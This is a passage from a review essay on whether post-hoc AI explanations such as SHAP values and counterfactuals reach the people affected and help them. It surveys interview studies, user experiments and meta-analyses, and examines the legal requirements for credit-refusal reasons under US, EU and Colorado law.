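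One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, described a message for the person affected by a decision, "no, because your balance is too low". The explanation becomes more technical as developers or auditors trace the decision further back. Some affected people may therefore receive reasons, though a one-line reason could come from a simple rule and need no post-hoc method. Two managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow black boxes in decision-making. If that is right, some lenders do not send customers SHAP values because they use models that do not need them. Evite and colleagues name the public as one of three groups that rely on explanations in finance, but they studied only the professionals.

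News organisations use models for less serious decisions, such as which articles to recommend. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine of these organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* None said their organisation used explanation algorithms for any purpose, although one thought the engineers "probably use everything". Three organisations had built dashboards that helped editors see what the recommender was doing. One interviewee mentioned only generic labels for readers, such as a note that a recommendation was based on the reader's area.

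Interviewees were unusually frank about why they did not tell readers more. One preferred not to "poke the bear" by giving readers something to complain about. Another said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in the first year after launch. A third compared explanations to the full control over recommendations that news sites had once given readers, and said the sites dropped it because it made it harder for them to promote stories they thought important. Bhatt and colleagues did not report commercial and editorial motives of this kind.

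The news study agrees only partly with the 2019 study, although Kareem and colleagues say that their results echo it. Both studies found that organisations kept most of their explanations internal. But engineers were the main users of explanation methods in the 2019 study, whereas engineers in the news study mostly checked recommendations by hand. News readers also need explanations less than people who have been refused a loan, so the news study provides little evidence about high-stakes decisions.

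The only figures on intended audiences come from the survey in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), in which 34 users of post-hoc methods answered questions about a recent project. Respondents could name more than one audience; 21 named machine-learning specialists, 17 named experts in other fields and 10 named non-experts. The last figure suggests that it is not rare to intend explanations for lay people. But only about six of the 34 worked in industry, the non-experts may not be the people affected, and an intended audience may never receive an explanation. Fifteen respondents said they had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

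None of these studies found organisations routinely giving affected people the output of a post-hoc method. But their samples are too small and varied to show that this is rare, and none was designed to count how often it happens. It is still plausible that explanations mostly stay inside organisations, but nobody has measured the extent to which they do.

### What a census would have to record

The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms were using AI. According to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of those using AI employed an explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values, and 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making. These figures show that explanation methods are common in British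 finance, but they don't show who receives the explanations. The regulators could easily add a question about recipients to the next edition, which A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports was planned for 2026.

A census of deployed systems would need to cover systems without explanations as well as those with them, and to draw its sample from something like a regulator's list of firms instead of from volunteers. For each system, it would have to record:

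- **The decision.** What the model decides or recommends, how many people it affects each year, and whether the organisation built it or bought it. A third of AI uses in the British survey came from outside suppliers, and a lender that buys a model may not be able to explain it.
- **The recipients.** Developers, staff who use the output, auditors, regulators and affected people need separate entries, because "end user" could cover several of them.
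- **The type of explanation.** *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that many policy texts do not specify whether an explanation should be local or global, or whether people should get it before or after the decision. A general leaflet about a credit model and a reason for one refusal should not count as the same thing.
- **The route.** An organisation may send explanations automatically, provide them on request or leave it to staff to pass them on by telephone. If customers have to ask, the census also needs to record how many do.
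- **The final wording.** Staff or a language model may rewrite the output before anyone sees it, so the census should keep both versions. It should also note whether the message is a notice that the law requires and whether a post-hoc method had any part in producing it.
- **What happened next.** Corrections, appeals and reversed decisions would show whether recipients used the explanation.

The results would depend heavily on whether the census counted systems or people. Imagine 100 lending systems, of which five send explanations to everyone they refuse. If each of those five refuses 100,000 people a year and each of the other 95 refuses 1,000, only 5% of the systems send explanations, but 84% of refused applicants receive one. It is equally possible that many small lenders explain their decisions and a few large ones do not. Interviews with one or two people per organisation cannot distinguish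 these situations.

Researchers would also need to check organisations' answers against the experience of refused applicants. A company may count an explanation as delivered because it appears somewhere in a customer's online account. Researchers could ask a random sample of refused applicants to share the messages they received and say whether they had noticed a reason in them.

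## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation may not help the person who receives it. She may not understand it, the reason it gives may be false, or she may understand a true reason and still make no better decisions. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and explanations that avoid one often have another.

### Explanations written by developers

Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers are the main users of explanation tools, so an organisation that wants to explain a model to outsiders may ask its engineers to write the text. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers do this. They gave 194 graduate students a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from eye photographs. The students had to explain both the device in general and individual results, a task designed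 to take about eight hours. Most had some experience in data science or software engineering, and all had recently taken lessons on explanation methods.

In the first experiment, 124 students worked under one of six versions of a policy. Some versions had a single sentence asking for clear, accessible explanations in plain language, and others added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose also varied. These differences had little effect. In the second experiment, all 70 students got the detailed list, and their grades depended on following it. This time the instructions also specified the readers, asking for a handbook for nurses or volunteers and a handout for patients.

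Nahar and colleagues judged that readers would need to know machine learning to understand 88% of the explanations. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye without describing what the highlighting meant. Two thirds of all explanations did not account for how people would use the device, for instance by leaving out what a patient should do next. Of the explanations meant for patients, 22% relied on unexplained medical terms. Even an expert could not have interpreted some of the explanations, including one that printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

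Grading made students follow more of the requirements, but it significantly reduced only one of these faults, the neglect of context, which remained in 24% of the handbooks and 79% of the patient handouts. The share of patient explanations that required knowledge of machine learning hardly changed, from 88% in the first experiment to 86% in the second.

Almost every student also failed the policy's reading test, which required text that a pupil in the eighth grade (aged about 13) could follow. Nahar and colleagues measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

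$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

Only four of the explanations for patients passed, but the test is hard to pass when the disease has a long name. "You have diabetic retinopathy" has four words and eleven syllables, which puts it at grade 18. A writer could pass by adding short words around the name without making the text any clearer.

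No patients or nurses read the explanations, so the failure rates are the researchers' judgements. The students also couldn't consult medical staff, as a company could. One explanation that Nahar and colleagues considered suitable hardly mentioned the model. It told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could cause blindness, and that she should see a specialist urgently. If this is what patients need, a more faithful account of the model's computation would not have improved the explanation.

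### What people think they understand

In an earlier experiment with lay people, reported in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter got no explanation. The others got the points table of an interpretable model, Shapley values for a neural network, or two counterfactuals for the same network, which gave the loan amount and the repayment period that would have led to approval. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic.

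| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Which facts counted for or against me (0–2 correct) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I could change my application to get the loan" (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Which changes would help (0–2 correct) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
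| "I could predict another decision" (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Effect of other facts (0–2 correct) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values helped people identify which facts had counted against them. They also made people more confident that they could change the outcome, but when tested on this, they scored almost the same as people given no explanation. One would expect this mistake from the lending example with Models A and B, since Shapley values do not show which changes would secure approval. Counterfactuals helped people predict the effect of the two features they mentioned, but left them worse at predicting the effect of other features than people given no explanation.

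The test questions make these differences hard to generalise. The correct way to change the loan amount was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000, and owning life insurance made approval less likely. Anyone who relied on common sense would have got both wrong, which may be why people without an explanation scored below 1.0, the score expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The experiment therefore measured how well each explanation conveyed the rules of a rather odd model. A points table lists those rules directly, so its best overall result is not surprising.

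### Reasons that platforms show the public

Social media platforms give explanations to the people their models affect, and outsiders can check some of them. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to collect TikTok's reasons for recommending videos. Because they controlled the accounts, they knew what each one had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok's explanations for 34% of the videos it was shown included "You commented on similar videos". Every explanation also included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country.

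A false reason of this kind doesn't help someone who wants to see fewer such videos, because it cites something she never did and so leaves her no behavior to change. The generic reasons are harder to assess. A video may well be popular in a country, but the audit cannot show whether that is why TikTok recommended it to this person. The 34% figure may also be out of date, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and that their results do not stay valid for long.

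Facebook's notices on advertisements give two kinds of reason, according to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of these notices. One part lists the advertiser's choices, such as location or interests. Facebook added another part in 2023 that lists the user's past activity. This second list comes from machine-learning models similar to those that help decide who sees an advertisement, so it may be only an approximate account of the decision. By the audit's standard, the first part should include every choice that led the advertiser to target the user, so a notice can fail even if everything in it is true. For example, the notice might tell a woman that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in her city but omit that the advertiser was also looking for people interested in losing weight.

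### Decisions made with a model's help

Most experiments on decisions involve people who use a model's advice, such as doctors, rather than the people it assesses. Early results were discouraging. In a vignette trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians descriptions of patients and advice from diagnostic models, some of which were deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) reported in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations had not helped people detect fraud or match papers to peer reviewers.

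The best summary of the evidence since then is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured effects as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g\approx\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations}-\text{mean accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of individual accuracy}}$$

People who had both a model's advice and an explanation did better than people who had neither ($g=0.52$), but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone ($g=0.09$, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects are 5.2 points and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

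Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers, and Haag excluded experiments that gave the same people several kinds of support.

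*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, describes an experiment of the excluded type that had a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without a model, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not significant. Another review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), concludes that results with saliency maps depended strongly on the model's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations. An average effect near zero could still include gains in particular tasks, such as the improvement among radiologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite.

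### Agreement and better judgement

Explanations can also raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $q$. A doctor follows it in a share $A$ of the cases where it is right and a share $B$ of those where it is wrong. Her accuracy is

$$qA+(1-q)(1-B)$$

Suppose a person chooses between two options with advice from a model that is right 80% of the time. She follows its advice at rate $A$ when it is correct and at rate $B$ when it is incorrect. If $A$ is 0.8 and $B$ is 0.6, she is right in 72% of cases. If an explanation makes her more trusting, so that $A$ rises to 0.9 and $B$ to 0.7, her accuracy rises to 78%, although she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that was right 40% of the time, the same change would make her less accurate. To show that an explanation improved judgement,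 researchers have to report separately how people responded to correct and incorrect advice.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the model's advice was correct. In a trial like this, any increase in agreement with the model counts as an increase in accuracy, and the results can't show what would have happened if the model had been wrong.

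Trials that include wrong advice have had conflicting results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but also sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Outside medicine, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income-prediction study in which people who saw feature-based explanations tended to rely too much on a model that was wrong.

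If people agree with a model too often, an organisation can ask for their own judgement before showing them the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared model advice accompanied by explanations with a procedure that collects the human and model judgements independently and has a person break the tie when they differ. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so were poor at breaking ties.

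### Where explanations have helped

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that all three types of explanation tested reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. This is probably because people miss clues in such texts that a model can point out. If so, explanations help most when they point out useful information that people would otherwise overlook, and help little when people can already see what matters.

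Explanations have sometimes helped people correct a model's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately included both right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people tried to understand radiology reports. When both they and the model were wrong at first, they moved towards the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the model's wrong one. This is encouraging for patients, although these participants were interpreting a report rather than challenging a decision about themselves.

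*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain among doctors. In this trial, 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw a language model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The 7.2-point difference has a wide confidence interval, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

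Part of this gain may have come from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in an analysis that controlled for the model's errors. But in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the difference (94.0% against 89.6%) was not significant. The reasoning also did not seem to help doctors notice mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of doctors who saw the reasoning followed the model, compared with 30.6% of those who saw the plain answer. Doctors who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, and 80% of them followed the model's first choice when it was wrong.

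Explanations might improve the fairness of decisions as well as their accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions, and warns that judging such systems on accuracy alone could encourage unfair ones. The prisoner might benefit from a fairer decision even if he never saw the explanation.

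### Judging one's own refusal

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority put participants closer to the position of an affected person by asking 8,860 British adults to imagine themselves as five different credit applicants. Participants saw each applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision, earning money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals.

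The first group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. The second saw only the features it had used, with their importance and direction. The third saw these features along with the sources of the data and the averages for past applicants. The fourth saw everything the third did, plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct answers in the first group and the difference from that share, in percentage points, for each of the others.

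| | Data list | Features used | Features and data | Features, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based too heavily on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who knew more about the algorithm felt more able to challenge it but were worse at recognising when its reasoning was wrong. Of the group given the data list, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so the list did not simply make people suspicious of every refusal. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule is good. This would also explain why full disclosure did so well in John-Mathews's experiment, which tested whether people could predict the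 algorithm, and so badly here, where they had to tell that it was wrong.

However, the two errors of reasoning are partly a matter of opinion. In both cases the algorithm refused credit to someone with a very high income (£180,000 in one and £280,000 in the other). Participants were marked correct if they thought the person should get credit, but a lender might reasonably disagree. The experiment also had no group that received no information, so it cannot show whether explanations are better than nothing.

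An explanation can also discourage people from contesting a decision by leaving out their grounds for doing so. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), John-Mathews repeated the loan experiment with 800 people. Half of them were refused by an algorithm because they were women, or were asked to imagine this. In this half, 58% of those without an explanation wanted to contest the decision, compared with 66% of those who saw Shapley values and 37% of those who saw counterfactuals. The counterfactuals included only the loan's size and length, not the applicant's sex. With 100 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, but the counterfactual group made significantly fewer critical comments (38% against 55%). A lender choosing explanations to minimize complaints would probably choose the counterfactuals.

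### A trial with refused applicants

None of these experiments followed people after a real refusal. To test whether explanations help, a lender could randomly assign refused applicants to different messages. One group would get only the lender's usual notice. The others would get the notice with feature attributions, with a counterfactual that the lender had confirmed by running the model, or with a copy of the data on file. The last option is worth testing because a data list did better than fuller explanations in the British experiment and costs little to produce.

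The main outcome should be the share of wrongly refused people who get the decision reversed. Counting complaints would not be enough, because an explanation might prompt many hopeless complaints or lead people with good cases to give up. To identify who was wrongly refused, reviewers would have to check the files of all refused applicants, including those who never complained, without knowing which message each person had received. They could find wrong data and relevant evidence that the model had not used. Errors in the model's predictions are harder to find, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could estimate how common these errors are by approving a small random share of applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays.

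Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused people get the decision reversed after the usual notice, and a better message would raise this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 680 wrongly refused people in each group. If one refusal in 20 is wrong, that means nearly 14,000 refused applicants per group.

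The lender should also record how many rightly refused people challenge the decision, and follow everyone for a year or two to see who applies again, gets a loan and repays it. An explanation that leads people to take on debts they can't repay has not helped them, even if it gets them approved. After the appeals period, the lender would have to correct every error the reviewers found, whichever message the applicant received.

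## How accurate must an explanation be in law?

Some countries legally require lenders to send a notice to refused applicants. American credit law requires the lender's actual reasons. European data protection law requires an account that the person can understand and use to contest the decision. From January 2027, a Colorado law will also give refused customers the data behind the decision. None of these laws sets a minimum level of fidelity, so courts must decide whether an approximate explanation is accurate enough.

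### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

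*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on Regulation B published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets the standard of accuracy. The lender's reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. According to the comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

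An applicant can therefore learn very little from an accurate notice. In the lending example, "income" and "debt" would be accurate reasons under both Model A and Model B, so she would not know whether she had to improve one or both.

The comments describe two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 45 and an applicant gets 18 points for income and 16 for debt:

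| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 18 | 16 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 25 |
| Average of those who just passed | 22 | 24 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 12 | 9 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 4 | 8 |

One method gives income as the main reason and the other gives debt, and the comments allow either method. When there are many factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

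This calculation is SHAP in a simple case. If a model adds up separate points $s_i$ for each factor, the marginal SHAP value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=s_i(x_i)-\text{average of } s_i \text{ in the comparison group}$$

which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. For such a model, a lender that uses SHAP with either comparison group is following a method that the comments expressly allow.

A model with interactions does not assign separate points to each factor. The comments allow other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but under Model A it is unclear what the results should be similar to. When the two factors are corrected one at a time, neither appears to be a reason for the refusal, while SHAP attributes half of the effect to each. The comments offer no way to choose between these answers.

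### The withdrawn circular on black-box models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The circular's first note stated that post-hoc explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

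The note did not specify how close an approximation had to be or how lenders should test it. High average accuracy may not be enough, because each applicant has her own right to accurate reasons. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and its software identifies the right principal reasons for 92% of them, 8,000 people get an inaccurate notice.

The CFPB withdrew the circular, which set out its interpretation of the law, on 12 May 2025. The Act, Regulation B and the official comments still require lenders to give the specific reasons they actually used, with no exception for complex models. A court could reach the circular's conclusion from these texts alone, but an applicant can no longer point to a current CFPB statement that lenders must validate their SHAP values.

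### What changed in 2026

The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, most importantly the rules on proving discrimination. The rules on refusal notices did not change, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the amendments.

The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* reports that federal banking agencies have also adopted more flexible guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets objects that this framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit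 without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. Examiners matter because an applicant usually cannot tell whether the reasons in her notice match the bank's model, whereas examiners can ask to see the model.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's Department of Law has included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Federal law already requires a lender to name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a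 refusal, but an applicant needs more than the supplier's name to find an error.

A bank can meet the duty to show data by copying the record, which requires no approximation. The copy gives people the evidence they need when their data are wrong, but it does not help someone whose data are correct and whose risk the model has estimated wrongly.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. She invoked Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

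Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. That included a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not explain her score. The ruling became final, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it because they thought the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

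CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which found clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had sent her suggested very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert listed what CK needed: her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

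The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must explain its calculation even when the calculation is complex.

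The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but "how far" may require more than one example of a change that would have led to approval. If the agency told CK only that it would have approved her at a different address, she would learn little about the effect of her age. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide what is sufficient.

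The Austrian court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice replied that people can check their personal data under a separate part of Article 15. It held that the agency had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent CK, but it did not give her a general right to the evidence needed to test an explanation. A person could therefore receive a clear explanation of the "principles actually applied" and still have to trust that the company's account was true.

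Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority could use this procedure to test an explanation on the person's behalf, although the judgment does not prescribe a method.

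*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, explains that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue. But the ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer makes her own genuine decision after seeing a score, the applicant may not have this right.

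### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Annex III includes most credit scoring of individuals. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated refusals.

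The wording concerns the decision as well as the model. A bank might tell an applicant that the system rated them as high risk, that the loan officer gave this rating the most weight, and that the officer also considered a recent missed payment. This would describe the system's role but not how it calculated the rating. Whether the explanation would be "meaningful" enough is open to dispute, especially if the officer nearly always follows the system.

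It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, separate from the main duties for high-risk systems. If the postponement covers only those duties, people may already have Article 86's right to an explanation. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the rules defining that status apply. AKOS says the postponement covers the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems, which supports the lender's argument,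 but it gives no separate date for Article 86. An applicant cannot safely rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

### Legal experts test the methods

Lawyers who have examined real post-hoc explanations were not convinced that these explanations meet the GDPR's requirements. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts to imagine advising a bank that used a random forest to refuse loans and sent customers an explanation. The model was trained on German credit data and was 81.5% accurate.

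Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP values, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE. One rule gave the reason for the refusal, and the other showed what would have led to approval. The experts judged each type of explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high risk and once for one it had wrongly refused.

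The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts saw an explanation as more compliant if it helped people exercise their rights. Their answers about the correct and the wrongful refusal differed little, so the researchers combined them. The similarity may mean that the explanations gave the experts little sign that one customer had grounds for a challenge.

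The study cannot show how a court would rule. The sample was small, with only four experts judging LORE, and they were advising an imaginary bank. State and colleagues also assumed that the explanations were faithful to the model, so solving the fidelity problem would not remove the experts' objections.

### Explanations as proof of discrimination

An explanation might also serve as evidence in a discrimination claim. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examine whether these methods could provide initial evidence that meets the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They conclude that the methods are often useful but not guaranteed to be accurate, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure that high-stakes decisions are fair.

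The difficulty of using an explanation as evidence of discrimination depends on the type of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and approves 60% of one ethnic group and 40% of another. Marginal SHAP values would correctly give ethnicity no share in any decision, but this does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination. Such a claim starts from the 20-point gap, which the approval rates show without any SHAP values. Conditional SHAP values could give ethnicity a share because it correlates with postcode, which might wrongly suggest that the model uses ethnicity.

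In the United States, the 2026 amendment to Regulation B makes such a gap less useful as evidence. The regulation had long recognised "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use it to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the new comments, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

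A post-hoc explanation cannot prove intent. It might show that rental history drove a refusal, and PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. But a claimant would still need other evidence, such as internal messages, of why the lender used those records. Claims based on group outcomes remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws, according to NCLC. The National Fair Housing Alliance has also asked a federal court to strike down the amendment.

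### Which duties an approximation could meet

An approximate explanation is most likely to satisfy the law where the law requires a short, true statement and the lender can check it against the model. It is least likely to do so where the law requires the data themselves or proof of intention.

| Duty | Could an approximate explanation meet it? |
|---|---|
| ECOA notice | Yes, if it identifies the principal factors that the model actually used for this applicant |
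| GDPR explanation | Possibly, if it leaves out detail without misdescribing the procedure actually applied |
| Article 86 explanation | Possibly, as part of a wider account of the decision |
| Colorado's duty to show data | No, because the customer must see the data |

American law would become clearer if an applicant sued a lender, obtained access to its model and showed that her notice named a factor that had made no difference and omitted one that had. The court would have to decide whether using a standard method in good faith excuses giving a wrong reason. It would also have to decide how to identify the principal reasons when factors interact, since different tests of fidelity can favour different explanations.

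The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide whether a surrogate can ever describe the principles "actually applied". A case could test this if the surrogate predicted the model's decision but relied on different features. If the Court rejected that explanation, companies would have to check that a surrogate matches the model's reasons as well as its decisions. The Court would also need to decide whether the applicant can see the results of that check or only the authority can. For Article 86, a court would first have to decide whether the right already applies, and then whether an account of the system's role must include the reasons for its output.

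## Do the same doubts apply to language models?

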